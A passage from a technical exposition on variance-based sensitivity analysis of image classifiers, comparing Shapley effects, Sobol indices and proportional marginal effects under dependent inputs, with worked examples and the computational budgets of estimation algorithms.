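X_1 and X_3 have correlation r, and X_2 is independent of both. X_1 could be darkness, X_3 noise, and X_2 a sharpening setting that changes how much the noise affects Y. The variance of Y is 2, of which X_1 and the product X_2X_3 each contribute 1.

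The Shapley effect of X_3 depends on what it adds to each set of the other variables:

| Variables already known | Share added by X_3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | r²/2 | 1/3 |
| X_1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| X_2 | (1 + r²)/2 | 1/6 |
| X_1 and X_2 | (1 − r²)/2 | 1/3 |

On its own, X_3 only helps predict X_1. If the analyst knows X_1, learning X_3 adds nothing, because the product averages zero while X_2 is unknown. If the analyst knows X_2, X_3 both determines the product and helps predict X_1. If the analyst knows both X_1 and X_2, the expected product is rX_1X_2, so learning X_3 adds only the part of the product that X_1 and X_2 don't predict.

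The weighted average is (3 + r²)/12. It exceeds the first-order index, r²/2, when r² is less than 3/5. It exceeds the total index, (1 − r²)/2, when r² is greater than 3/7. When r² lies between 3/7 and 3/5, the Shapley effect of X_3 is therefore larger than both of its Sobol indices. This corresponds to correlations between about 0.655 and 0.775, positive or negative. With r² = 1/2, the results are:

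| | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 12/24 | 10/24 | 6/24 |
| X_2 | 0 | 7/24 | 12/24 |
| X_3 | 6/24 | 7/24 | 6/24 |

The Sobol indices of X_3 cover only the cases where it comes first or last. They miss the case where X_3 follows X_2 and adds 3/4 of the variance, so an analyst cannot use them as limits on the Shapley effect of X_3.

The equal-split formula also explains the failure. It still holds for dependent inputs if each set's Harsanyi dividend replaces its variance share. The dividend of a set is its closed index minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. Plischke shows that the first-order index and the average of the first-order and total indices remain valid bounds if no dividend is negative. Dividends are never negative for independent inputs, because they equal the variance shares, but they can be negative for two variables that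 carry the same information. With r² = 1/2, the dividend of X_1 and X_3 is −1/4. In the blur example with recorded zeros, the dividend of the switch and the strength is −9/11. Each variable receives half of this, which leaves positive Shapley effects of 9/11 − 9/22 = 9/22 for the switch and 1 − 9/22 = 13/22 for the strength.

### One-to-one relations and impossible combinations

Two variables with a one-to-one relation provide the same information, because the value of either determines the value of the other. By symmetry, they have equal Shapley effects. Owen and Prieur give the example Y = 1,000,000X_1 + X_2, where X_1 is always a million times X_2. X_1 has by far the larger coefficient and variance, but each variable gets half of the variance of Y. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable because Y is a function of either variable alone.

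A random severity setting can create such relations among several strengths. If the severity determines blur, noise and darkness, and the analyst can work out the severity from any one of them, the strength that comes first in an order is assigned all the variance. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/3 for any network whose output varies with the severity. The switch and recorded strength in the blur example have unequal shares because the strength determines the switch, but knowing that the blur is on leaves two possible strengths.

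For the same reason, changing a variable's units does not change the Shapley effects. A rotation angle gets the same share of the variance in degrees as in radians, and an analyst can replace a blur strength with its logarithm without changing its share. Owen and Prieur show that any reversible change to individual variables leaves all the Shapley effects the same.

Shapley effects are also defined when some combinations of inputs are impossible, because S(u) uses only expected outputs for values that can occur. Owen and Prieur illustrate this with the weight of a sea turtle and two yes-or-no variables, whether it is male and whether it carries eggs. No turtle is both male and carrying eggs, but the formula still gives each variable a share of the variance.

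The same calculation applies to a program that never both blurs and erases part of a picture. Suppose it blurs 40 per cent of pictures, erases part of 10 per cent and leaves the rest untouched, and either transformation lowers the score by 0.2. The blur switch alone explains 2/3 of the variance and the erasing switch alone explains 1/9. The Shapley effect of blur is then (2/3 + 1 − 1/9)/2 = 7/9, and that of erasing is 2/9. Blur has the larger effect because it occurs more often, even though both transformations lower the score by the same amount. The calculation never uses the network's score for a picture with both transformations.

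## Estimating the indices and what it costs

The examples so far had few enough combinations of inputs to calculate every index exactly. For a real network, the analyst has to estimate the indices from a sample of transformed pictures, and the computing time depends mainly on the number of forward passes. In one forward pass, or run, the network computes all its activations and outputs for one picture.

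The same sample can be used to estimate the indices for every neuron, because the choice of which variables to freeze and which to redraw does not depend on the output. Kharyuk and colleagues recorded 205,672 activations in AlexNet, and estimating indices for all of them takes no more runs than estimating them for one, but it does take more memory. Storing every activation as a four-byte number for the 2.4 million pictures in one of their samples would take about 1.9 terabytes. A program can avoid storing them all by updating a few running totals for each neuron.

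### Sobol indices

Pick-freeze sampling takes one run for each row of A, B and the d swapped copies of A. If each table has N rows, estimating the first-order and total indices of all d variables takes N(d + 2) runs. With eight variables and 1,000 rows per table, this is 10,000 runs.

An analyst who also wants the interaction between each pair of variables adds d copies of B, each with one column from A, for a total of N(2d + 2) runs. The copy of A with column i from B and the copy of B with column j from A share only columns i and j, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the variance that the pair explains. Subtracting the effects of the two single variables leaves their interaction.

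The four indices based on the Rosenblatt transform take more runs to estimate because each variable needs its own transform. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) gives the number of runs as 4dN.

The number of rows needed depends on how small the indices are. A closed index is a correlation between two outputs, and with N rows, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 1/√N. With 10,000 rows the standard error is about 0.01, too large to distinguish an index of 0.01 from zero. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

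### Double loops for Shapley effects

A Shapley effect requires the explained variance of many sets of variables. The algorithms that Song, Nelson and Staum proposed in 2016 estimate the effect with two nested loops. They take one order of the variables at a time and add the variables to a set u in that order. For each u, the outer loop draws values for the variables outside u. The inner loop then draws the variables in u several times, given those values, and runs the network each time. The variance of the inner outputs, averaged over the outer draws, estimates E[Var(Y | X_-u)], the numerator of the total index of u. The increase in this estimate when a variable joins u is that variable's credit for that order.

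When u contains every variable, the quantity is simply Var(Y), which the program estimates from a separate sample of N_v runs. With m orders, N_o outer draws and N_i inner draws, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give the total cost as

N_v + m(d − 1)N_oN_i

The exact-permutation algorithm goes through all d! orders. Song and colleagues recommended three inner draws for it and as many outer draws as the available compute allows. The random-permutation algorithm samples m orders, for which they recommended one outer draw, three inner draws and as many orders as possible.

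One outer draw per order is enough. Suppose that a variable's credit has variance B between orders, and that estimating it from a single outer draw adds variance W. With N_o outer draws per order, the average over m orders has variance B/m + W/(mN_o). For a fixed total number of outer draws, K = mN_o, this equals (BN_o + W)/K, which is smallest when N_o = 1. More outer draws for the same order reduce only the second term of the variance, while more orders reduce both.

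The algorithms use the total index as the value function because estimates of the closed index would be biased. The closed index would be estimated from the variance of the inner averages, which includes noise because each average uses only N_i draws. On average, this variance equals the explained variance plus 1/N_i of the remaining variance. If a set of variables explains 20 per cent of the variance, three inner draws would give an estimate of about 47 per cent on average. The sample variance used for the total index is unbiased, even with two inner draws.

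The exact algorithm needs many more runs as the number of variables grows. With three inner draws, it takes 1,440 runs per outer draw for five variables and 846,720 for eight. But many orders of the variables pass through the same sets, and eight variables have only 254 sets, excluding the empty and full ones. An analyst can estimate the value of each set once and combine the results using the weights in the Shapley formula, which takes 762 runs per outer draw. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) describes this and the sampling of orders as the two classical ways to combine the estimates.

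Iooss and Prieur point out that the exact algorithm also estimates the Sobol indices. The random algorithm does not estimate them accurately because it uses only one outer draw for each set.

The analyst can compute confidence intervals without further runs. For the random algorithm, the analyst can divide the standard deviation of a variable's credits by √m to get the standard error. Another option is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on orders resampled from the original ones. For the exact algorithm, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque resample whole blocks, each made up of one outer draw and its inner runs, because the runs within a block are not independent.

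### Swapping one variable at a time

If the inputs are independent, pick-freeze sampling can replace the double loop. The algorithm in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) starts with two independent settings of all the variables, x and y, and a random order of the variables. It runs the network on x, then replaces the values in x with those in y one at a time, in that order, running the network after each replacement. For d variables, this takes d + 1 runs, or (d + 1)N for N repetitions.

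After each replacement, half the squared difference between the current output and the first output estimates the numerator of the total index for the variables replaced so far. The credit for a variable is the change in this quantity when the algorithm replaces it. In the blur example with an independent strength, suppose that x has the blur on at strength 2 and y has it off at strength 1:

| Order of replacement | Outputs | Credit for switch | Credit for strength |
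|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, strength | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Strength, switch | 2, 1, 0 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The credits in each row add up to 2, which is half the squared difference between the first and last outputs. Over many repetitions, the credits average 19/32 for the switch and 3/32 for the strength. Dividing by Var(Y) = 11/16 gives the Shapley effects, 19/22 and 3/22.

Goda compared this algorithm with the random-permutation double loop on a test function with ten variables. At nearly equal numbers of runs, the newer algorithm's sum of squared errors was about a tenth of the double loop's. The double loop gave the least important variable a negative estimate, which can also happen with the newer algorithm in small samples. The newer algorithm is more accurate because it estimates each credit directly. The double loop estimates the variances for two neighbouring sets from separate runs and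 subtracts them, so the difference contains the errors of both. With swapping, the two estimates share their first run and differ in one variable, so a variable that the network ignores always gets a credit of exactly zero.

Reusing the y of one repetition as the x of the next reduces the number of model runs to dN + 1, but the analyst loses the simple unbiased estimate of the error. Goda doubts that quasi-random points, which cover the input space more evenly than random ones, would speed up the algorithm much, because the order of the variables is a discrete random choice. Quasi-random points can help with estimating Sobol indices, and Kharyuk and colleagues used them for this.

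For eight independent variables, each repetition takes nine runs for the Shapley effects and ten for the first-order and total Sobol indices. Shapley effects therefore do not inherently require more computation than Sobol indices. The additional computation comes mainly from dependence between the variables.

### Conditional sampling

When the inputs are dependent, the analyst has to draw the unknown variables from their distribution given the known ones, instead of mixing values from x and y. A program that samples the variables in a fixed sequence can already do this when the known variables come first in that sequence. But an order in the Shapley calculation can begin with any variables, so the analyst needs a way to sample given any of the 2^d − 2 possible sets of known variables.

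Sampling one variable given the other is easy for a switch and its recorded strength. When the switch is known, the program draws the strength as it normally would, and a known strength determines the switch. The program can handle each transformation's pair separately because the pairs are independent.

Sampling takes a little more work when the number of transformations is capped. If at most two of five switches can be on, there are 16 allowed combinations. If blur is known to be on, five remain, and the program draws one in proportion to its original probability. For a rectangle that must fit inside the picture, the program can keep a known size and draw positions until one fits, or keep a known position and draw sizes until one fits.

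Conditional sampling is harder when a random severity setting only partly determines the strengths. Drawing a blur strength for a given severity is simple, but drawing a severity for a given blur strength requires Bayes' rule, which weights each severity by how likely it is to produce that strength. Hirono and Goda describe the same difficulty in engineering models that first draw the parameters of a load's distribution and then the load.

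Estimation is hardest when the conditions are measured in real photographs. The analyst can draw darkness, noise and blur together by picking a photograph at random. But drawing noise and blur for a given darkness would require several photographs with exactly that darkness, and there may be only one.

### Estimates from existing photographs

A nearest-neighbour method uses photographs with similar values instead. To estimate how much variance remains when darkness is known, the program takes each photograph, finds the few closest to it in darkness, and calculates the variance of the network's output among them. Hirono and Goda note that Broto, Bachoc and Depecker developed methods of this kind for unknown input distributions. If the analyst studies the photographs as they are, each needs only one forward pass, however many sets of variables the calculation uses.

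The method becomes less accurate as the number of known conditions grows, because the nearest photographs are farther away. Suppose 1,000 photographs are spread evenly over the possible values. With one condition, an interval containing three photographs covers 0.3 per cent of the range. With five conditions, a box containing three photographs must cover 31 per cent of each range, and with ten conditions, 56 per cent. The known conditions therefore vary considerably among the neighbours, and the estimated remaining variance tends to be too high.

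Monteiro and colleagues study this problem for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a system fails. They note that existing Shapley methods typically suit fewer than ten inputs, and propose estimating probability densities from a single sample of failures. A misclassified picture could count as a failure.

### Surrogate models

If the model takes a lot of computation to run, the analyst can fit a surrogate, an approximation that takes little computation, and apply the sampling algorithms to the surrogate. Bahr and colleagues, for example, fitted a polynomial to 1,000 runs of their weld classifier. Iooss and Prieur used Gaussian processes, which predict the output at a new point from the outputs at nearby points. They measured accuracy with a predictivity coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions.

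On the Ishigami function, a standard test function with three variables, they got the following results:

| Runs of the original function | Predictivity |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.98 |

Estimating the Shapley effects took 82,000 evaluations of the surrogate. The estimates were accurate when the surrogate's predictivity was 0.98, but their accuracy fell rapidly with less accurate surrogates.

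The second application was a simulation of ultrasonic weld inspection with 11 inputs, some of them strongly correlated. A surrogate based on 500 runs had a predictivity of 0.87, compared with 0.25 for a linear model. Estimating the Shapley effects took about 300,000 surrogate evaluations, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals were about four percentage points wide. As a check, Iooss and Prieur fixed the three inputs with the smallest effects, which together accounted for about 6 per cent of the variance, and the variance of the surrogate's output fell by 5.3 per cent.

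These intervals cover only the error from sampling orders and inputs, not the surrogate's own error. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque developed a method that includes both. The weld estimates changed little between 300 and 500 runs, although the surrogate's predictivity rose from 0.29 to 0.87. A mediocre surrogate can therefore sometimes give usable Shapley effects, but relying on this without such a check would be risky.

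For image classifiers, surrogates make sense when the analyst studies a few outputs of a large network. They are less attractive for maps of individual neurons, since AlexNet alone would need 205,672 surrogates. A surrogate reduces the computation each run needs, but it does not make conditional sampling easier.

### Coupled Markov chains

Goda's swapping algorithm has a version for dependent inputs that also takes (d + 1)N runs. After each step, it redraws all the variables replaced so far, given the others. If it makes these draws independently at every step, neighbouring outputs can differ for reasons unrelated to the variable being credited, which makes the estimates noisy. The algorithm also requires exact sampling from every conditional distribution.

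In October 2026, Hirono and Goda addressed both problems with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts from an allowed setting and repeatedly changes the unknown variables by a random rule that preserves their conditional distribution. After many changes, the setting is approximately a draw from that distribution. The program must be able to sample all the variables together and apply such a rule, but it does not need to draw directly from the conditional distributions.

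The chains are coupled in two ways. First, the chains for different steps of an order use the same random numbers, so their outputs tend to move together and the differences between them vary less. Second, each chain has a copy that runs one step behind, which removes the error from stopping early. The copy at step t − 1 has the same distribution as the main chain at step t − 1, so the difference between the main chain at step t and the copy at step t − 1 is, on average, the one-step change in the expected result. Adding up these differences corrects the result, on average, to what an infinitely long chain would give. The sum is finite because the two chains stay together once they reach the same setting, so all later differences are zero.

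Hirono and Goda first tested the method on eight two-valued variables arranged in a ring, each tending to match its neighbours. This is a fair stand-in for a set of dependent transformation switches, and its 256 combinations are few enough to calculate the Shapley effects exactly. With 8,192 random orders, the results were:

| Method | Runs | Typical error | Squared error × runs |
|---|---|---|---|
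| Coupled chains with correction | 475,005 | 0.0161 | 122 |
| Same chains without correction | 466,944 | 0.0197 | 180 |
| Corrected chains with separate random numbers | 475,035 | 0.0220 | 229 |
| Double loop with exact conditional draws | 180,224 | 0.0271 | 132 |
| Swapping with exact conditional draws | 73,728 | 0.0223 | 37 |

The last column measures efficiency, and lower is better. Coupled chains had the smallest error, but swapping with exact conditional draws, which also used shared random numbers, was more than three times as efficient. So an analyst who can draw exactly from the conditional distributions, as with switches and strengths, has little reason to use Markov chains.

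The correction removed a bias. The exact variance of the output was 3.371. The uncorrected chains gave 3.276 on average, while the corrected chains gave 3.370. Using more orders would not reduce the error in the uncorrected chains.

The other tests used a flood model and a model of a material's conductivity, each with nine inputs. Sharing random numbers between steps reduced the variance of the estimates by 60 to 78 per cent. The correction was less useful with few runs. In the flood model, with about 5,100 runs, the corrected and uncorrected chains had nearly equal errors in one version (0.0177 and 0.0176), and the uncorrected chains had a smaller error in the other (0.0198 against 0.0214). With that many runs, the correction added at least as much error through noise as it removed by reducing bias.

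### The budgets of the 2025 study

For their first set of five transformations, Kharyuk and colleagues used eight variables in the Sobol analysis: one for each transformation, plus the image's class, the data set it came from and the order of the transformations. They estimated second-order indices too, so each row took 2 × 8 + 2 = 18 runs. For AlexNet, with 2^17 rows, the total was

2^17 × 18 = 2,359,296

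The first-order and total indices alone would have taken 1,310,720 network evaluations. With 2^17 independent rows, the standard error of a small first-order index would be about 0.003. Quasi-random points may reduce this error.

For the Shapley values, they used 256 orders, 15 variables, 64 outer draws and 16 inner draws:

2^8 × 15 × 2^6 × 2^4 = 3,932,160

They estimated the means and variances from a further 262,144 samples. The budgets for the three networks were:

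| Network | Activations | Sobol samples | Shapley samples | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 205,672 | 2,359,296 | 3,932,160 | 256 |
| VGG11 | 1,539,560 | 589,824 | 491,520 | 128 |
| ResNet18 | 553,448 | 2,359,296 | 1,966,080 | 256 |

The paper does not explain the number 15, but it matches the total of seven strengths and positions, five switches, and three variables for class, data set and order. The program therefore seems to have treated each of these as a separate player, and the researchers seem to have combined the shares for each transformation afterwards. As the earlier example with blur and erasing showed, adding separate shares can give a slightly different result from merging the variables first.

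The study sampled 256 of the 15! (about 1.3 trillion) possible orders of the 15 variables. The error from sampling orders at random depends on how many are sampled, not on what fraction of the total they make up. A variable's credit in one order, as a share of the variance, lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5. Sampling 256 orders therefore adds a standard error of at most 0.5/16, or about 0.03, to each variable's share. That is small for a share of 0.5 but large for a share of 0.05. Because the study used the same pictures and orders for every neuron, an unlucky sample can also distort the results for many neurons in the same direction.

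With the recommended one outer and three inner draws, the same budget would have covered about 87,000 orders. It would also have been enough to estimate all 32,766 sets of the 15 variables, with 40 outer draws per set and three inner draws per outer draw. Those estimates would have allowed an exact average over every order.

Merging each switch with its strengths first would have helped even more. The eight merged variables are independent, so Goda's original algorithm works without conditional sampling if it swaps each switch together with its strengths. At nine runs per repetition, AlexNet's Shapley budget would have allowed about 437,000 repetitions.

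### Randomness missing from the list of variables

The formulas above assume that the listed variables determine the output. This assumption fails if the program makes other random choices during each run, such as which photograph to transform or which pixels receive noise. Kharyuk and colleagues list the image's class and data set among their variables, but not the particular image. Each class had 732 training images and 50 validation images. If the program picks a new one for each run, the estimates contain some variance that none of the listed variables accounts for.

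Let g(X) be the average output for a given setting X of all the listed variables, and let v = E[Var(Y | X)]/Var(Y) be the share of the output variance that remains when those variables are known. The results below compare the estimates with the indices of g, expressed as shares of Var(Y).

Choosing the images independently makes first-order estimates noisier but does not change them on average. The estimates come from the covariance of two outputs that share one variable, and independently chosen images add nothing to that covariance.

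Total indices rise. For variable i, the squared-difference estimator compares two runs that share every listed variable except i, but the images also differ. By the law of total variance,

E[Var(Y | X_-i)] = E[Var(g(X) | X_-i)] + E[Var(Y | X)]

The last term is v × Var(Y) for every i, so every total index rises by v. A variable that has no effect gets a total index of v instead of 0.

In the double loop for Shapley effects, the same amount v is added to the estimate for every set u that contains at least one variable. The empty set has a worth of 0 by definition, so the first variable to join the set is credited with an extra v. For later variables, the added amounts cancel. Each variable comes first in 1/d of the orders, so each Shapley effect rises by v/d. The effects still sum to 1, so checking their sum does not reveal the error. The swapping algorithm has the same error, because its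 first comparison is also between two different images.

Suppose that in the blur example with an independent strength, differences between images add a variance of 11/16 to the output, without interacting with the blur. The total variance doubles, and v = 1/2:

| | Switch | Strength | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index, image listed | 9/22 | 1/22 | 11/22 |
| First-order index, image not listed | 9/22 | 1/22 | – |
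| Total index, image listed | 10/22 | 2/22 | 11/22 |
| Total index, image not listed | 21/22 | 13/22 | – |
| Shapley effect, image listed | 19/44 | 3/44 | 22/44 |
| Shapley effect, image not listed | 30/44 | 14/44 | – |

Leaving out the image raises the Shapley effect of the strength from 7 to 32 per cent. If blur harmed some images more than others, v would also include the interaction between blur and image, part of which should be attributed to blur.

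Adding up the shares of several players makes the error uneven across transformations. In the first transformation set of the 2025 study, erasing had five variables (a switch and four for the rectangle), while greyscale conversion had only a switch. If the researchers treated all 15 variables as separate players and summed the shares within each transformation, an unlisted choice of image would add v/3 to erasing's total but only v/15 to greyscale conversion's.

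An analyst can estimate v by running the network twice with the same listed variables and a new image each time, then dividing half the average squared difference between the two outputs by Var(Y). A better solution is to make the image one of the listed variables. The program can draw a number between 0 and 1 and convert it to a position in the list of images for the chosen class and data set. This number is independent of the other variables even though the image lists have different lengths. Including it adds one run to each row of the Sobol design and one to each repetition of the swapping algorithm.

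## What a Shapley effect does and does not show about a network

Even without sampling error, a Shapley effect depends on both the network and the input distribution. When the transformation variables are dependent, a variable can have a large effect because of how the program draws the pictures rather than how the network responds to them.

### Credit for variables the network ignores

Suppose again that the output is Y = X_1, and that the network ignores X_2, which has correlation r with X_1. X_2 explains a fraction r² of the variance on its own and adds nothing once the analyst knows X_1. Its Shapley effect is the average of these two values, r²/2, and X_1 gets the remaining 1 − r²/2. Herin and colleagues use the name "Shapley's joke" for cases like this, where an unused variable gets a share of the variance. With r = 0.8, that share is 32 per cent.

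The same thing happens when the variables are on/off switches. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example in which the function returns X_1, and X_2 is a two-valued variable that matches X_1 with some fixed probability. Suppose a program blurs half its pictures, and its sharpening switch matches its blur switch nine times out of ten. The correlation is again 0.8, so sharpening gets a Shapley effect of 0.32 even if the network reacts only to blur.

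People disagree about whether it is an error to credit a variable that the network does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this debate about "indirect influence". Adler and colleagues measure a variable by the information it carries, so they think an unused variable can rightly receive credit. Merrick and Taly find such credit paradoxical.

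X_2 does carry information about Y. With r = 0.8, someone who knows only X_2 can predict Y with 64 per cent less squared error than someone who knows neither variable. If X_1 is the darkness of real night photographs and X_2 is their noise, measuring the noise could help predict when the classifier will do badly, even though noise doesn't affect the classifier. This is a much weaker reason to give X_2 a share of the variance if the two variables are dependent only because of the sampling code. Sharpening, for example, would have a Shapley effect of zero if the programmer drew the two switches independently.

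### Dilution among redundant variables

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, dispute the claim that Shapley values solve the problem of correlated inputs. In one of their examples, the expected output is βX_1, where X_1 has variance 1, and all d variables are identical. The output variance is β², and Shapley values divide this variance equally, so each variable gets β²/d. With ten variables, X_1 gets a tenth of the variance, and so does each of the nine copies that the formula doesn't use. With a hundred, each gets 1 per cent, and an analyst might conclude that none of them matters.

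Dilution can also change a ranking. Suppose darkness and erasing are independent, do not interact, and explain 60 and 40 per cent of the variance respectively. If the program lists darkness twice, as a brightness factor and as an equivalent exposure time, each version gets 30 per cent and erasing ranks first.

One reply is that no measure could do better with exact copies. The formulas βX_1 and βX_2 give the same output for every picture the program can produce, so, as Cho and Joseph note about a similar example, we can't tell from the joint distribution which variable the formula contains. Verdinelli and Wasserman would prefer a measure that makes this uncertainty explicit. Their "decorrelated" measure is the total index that a variable would have if it were independent of the others, rescaled by its variance. In the example, it equals β² whatever the correlation, but with perfect correlation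 any confidence interval for it would be infinitely long. They accept that the correct answer is a matter of opinion.

They also question the axioms behind the Shapley value. The average covers every set of variables, and most of these sets predict the output poorly, so it is unclear why a variable's contribution to them should count. It is also unclear whether a Shapley value ten times as large means that a variable is ten times as important. The total index is easier to interpret because it is the prediction error that results from dropping the variable. For general use, they recommend dividing this error by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the variable's squared coefficient.

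Verdinelli and Wasserman make a possible exception for computer experiments in which the user controls the input distribution, and transforming images is such an experiment. But a user with that control can often draw the variables independently, which removes the dilution.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues proposed proportional marginal effects to stop unused variables from receiving credit. Like Shapley effects, these effects are non-negative, sum to 1, and average what each variable adds over all the orders in which variables can join a set. Unlike Shapley effects, they give the orders unequal weights, and their value function has to be the total index because the closed index would give different results.

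The weight of an order is inversely proportional to the product of the total indices of its first variable, its first two variables together, and so on up to the full set. Orders that start with variables with small total indices therefore get the most weight. In the limit, if a variable has a total index of zero and adds nothing to the loss from dropping other variables, it comes first in every order that still has weight, and its credit there is zero.

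With two variables, the order that starts with X_1 has a weight proportional to 1/T_1, and the other order has a weight proportional to 1/T_2. X_1 gets T_1 when it comes first and 1 − T_2 when it comes second. The weighted average is

PME_1 = [T_2 × T_1 + T_1 × (1 − T_2)] / (T_1 + T_2) = T_1 / (T_1 + T_2)

With two variables, proportional marginal effects divide the output variance in proportion to the variables' total indices. If Y = X_1 and r is the correlation between X_1 and X_2, the total indices are 1 − r² and 0, so the proportional marginal effects are 1 and 0 unless the correlation is perfect.

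Proportional effects also satisfy the axiom of equal proportional gains instead of balanced contributions. Under this axiom, removing either of two variables from the list changes the other's share by the same factor.

Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.001X_3. All three variables are normally distributed with a variance of 1, X_1 and X_3 have a correlation of 0.9, and X_2 is independent of both. Their formulas give:

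| | Coefficient | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 1 | 0.2977 | 0.5004 |
| X_2 | 1 | 0.4996 | 0.4996 |
| X_3 | 0.001 | 0.2028 | 0.0000005 |

If X_1 is darkness, X_2 the size of an erased rectangle and X_3 noise, the network barely reacts to noise. Noise still has a Shapley effect of 20 per cent, almost entirely because noise and darkness are dependent. The proportional effect assigns that share of the variance to darkness instead.

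Proportional effects can also separate variables the model does use. Herin and colleagues tested both measures on a robot arm with four segments, where the output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. The four angles were strongly correlated. Their Shapley effects lay between 6.4 and 10.2 per cent, and their proportional effects between 4.9 and 14.9 per cent. The longest segment's share was 35.4 per cent with Shapley effects and 48 per cent with proportional effects. Proportional effects therefore give a clearer ranking, but the test can't show that it is more accurate, because there is no true ranking to compare it with.

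### What proportional effects give up

Unlike Shapley effects, proportional effects are not additive, so the result of combining thousands of neurons depends on whether the analyst combines them before or after dividing.

Proportional effects are also unstable when variables are nearly redundant. If Y = X_1 and the correlation between X_1 and X_2 is 0.99, the total index of X_1 is only 0.02, because X_2 predicts X_1 so well. If the total index of X_2 were estimated at 0.01 instead of 0, X_2 would get a third of the variance despite being unused. At a correlation of exactly 1, both total indices are zero and each variable gets half the variance, so proportional effects do not prevent dilution among exact copies.

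Switches cause a more serious problem. In the blur example with recorded zeros, the switch has a total index of 0. For any network that responds to the blur strength, the switch therefore has a proportional effect of 0 and the strength has one of 1. When Herin and colleagues define an unused input, they assume that no input is a function of the others, which rules out this way of recording the variables.

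An analyst who computes Shapley effects from every set of variables can use the same estimates to compute proportional effects, with no further network runs. Proportional effects require all 2^d − 1 total indices, however. Sampling a few hundred orders of the variables with equal weight, as one can for Shapley effects, is not enough, because the weights depend on the indices.

### PRIME

Cho and Joseph extended proportional marginal effects to noisy data with many inputs. Their method, PRIME, first selects the variables that matter and then divides the variance among those alone. It starts from a linear fit and keeps adding the variable that most increases the explained variance, until the gain is no larger than a margin for random error. It then removes any variable whose removal lowers the explained variance by no more than that margin. The variables that remain get a proportional marginal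 effect, and the removed ones get zero.

Selecting q variables reduces the number of sets from 2^d to 2^q. PRIME also reduces the upward bias of the nearest-neighbour method by fitting a straight line (or plane) to the neighbours' outputs and using the variance around it.

Cho and Joseph tested PRIME on a function with five active variables and five unused ones, each closely related to an active one. With 100 observations and a correlation of 0.9 between the underlying pairs, PRIME usually assigned the unused variables an effect of zero. Its average error was 0.103, compared with 0.748 for an earlier estimator of proportional effects that adjusts for noise. Without the selection step, PRIME's error was 0.134, so most of the improvement came from better estimation. Selection also reduced the number of sets of variables it needed from 1,024 to a median of 32.

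PRIME's noise correction could help when a program picks a new image for each run without listing the image as a variable, since the differences between images then act as noise. But PRIME handles only continuous outputs, such as an activation, a loss or a class probability, and not the predicted class. Its theory also assumes that the inputs are continuous, which excludes on/off switches, and that there is a unique smallest set of variables that predicts the output fully. If two variables are identical, all their credit goes to whichever one the selection step keeps.

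### Interaction and dependence in one number

A Shapley effect doesn't show whether a variable gets its share from an interaction or from dependence, a limitation that Monteiro and colleagues also note. Two models illustrate this. In both, X_1 and X_2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first, Y = X_1 + X_1X_2 and the two inputs are independent. In the second, Y = X_1 and the inputs have a correlation r of about 0.71 (r² = 1/2).

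| | Interaction, no dependence | Dependence, no interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley effect of X_1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley effect of X_2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First-order index of X_2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total index of X_2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Proportional marginal effect of X_2 | 1/3 | 0 |

The two models have identical Shapley effects, although X_2 affects the output only in the interaction model. Their Sobol indices differ because, in the interaction model, X_2 explains none of the output variance by itself but is needed for an accurate prediction. In the dependence model, X_2 explains half the variance by itself but adds nothing once X_1 is known.

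The Sobol indices are less helpful when the same variable interacts with one input and is correlated with another. In the model Y = X_1 + X_2X_3 from Iooss and Prieur, X_3 interacts with X_2 and is correlated with X_1. With r² = 1/2, the Shapley effect of X_3 is 7/24. Their formula shows that 3/24 comes from its correlation with X_1 and 4/24 from the product. The first-order and total indices of X_3 are both 6/24, and an analyst who saw only these numbers could not work out the split.

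Giving one combined share is reasonable if the analyst only wants to know how the variance is associated with the conditions. To find interactions in the network's response, the analyst can draw the variables independently and compute their Sobol indices, since any interaction then comes from the network.

### How the program records a variable

The Shapley effect of the blur switch in the running example is 9/22 if the program records a strength of 0 for unblurred pictures, and 19/22 if it keeps the latent strength. The network and its images are the same in both cases.

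The results change again under other recording rules, such as entering a strength of 1, the weak setting, whenever the blur is off. Under this rule, a recorded strength of 2 means that the blur is on, but a strength of 1 could mean that it is weak or off. The recorded strength alone explains 25/33 of the variance, and the Shapley effect of the switch is (9/11 + 1 − 25/33)/2 = 35/66.

| Strength recorded when the blur is off | Switch, Shapley | Strength, Shapley | Switch, proportional | Strength, proportional |
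|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Latent strength, 1 or 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The value entered for unblurred images never affects those images, but it determines which variable ranks first. The proportional effects are even more sensitive to this value than the Shapley effects are.

This is consistent with Owen and Prieur's finding that reversible changes to individual variables leave Shapley effects the same. Their finding doesn't cover replacing the latent strength with the recorded strength, which is the latent strength multiplied by the switch and so depends on both variables. The replacement is also irreversible, because latent strengths of 1 and 2 both become 0 when the blur is off.

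All three sets of shares correctly describe how informative the recorded numbers are about the output, but they don't describe the network alone. The latent strength is the best choice for comparing the program's two decisions, whether to blur and how strongly, because it keeps them separate. An analyst who only wants the share for blur doesn't have to choose between the versions. The switch and the strength can be merged into one variable, which carries the same information about the output in all three.

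### Adding up the shares of a transformation

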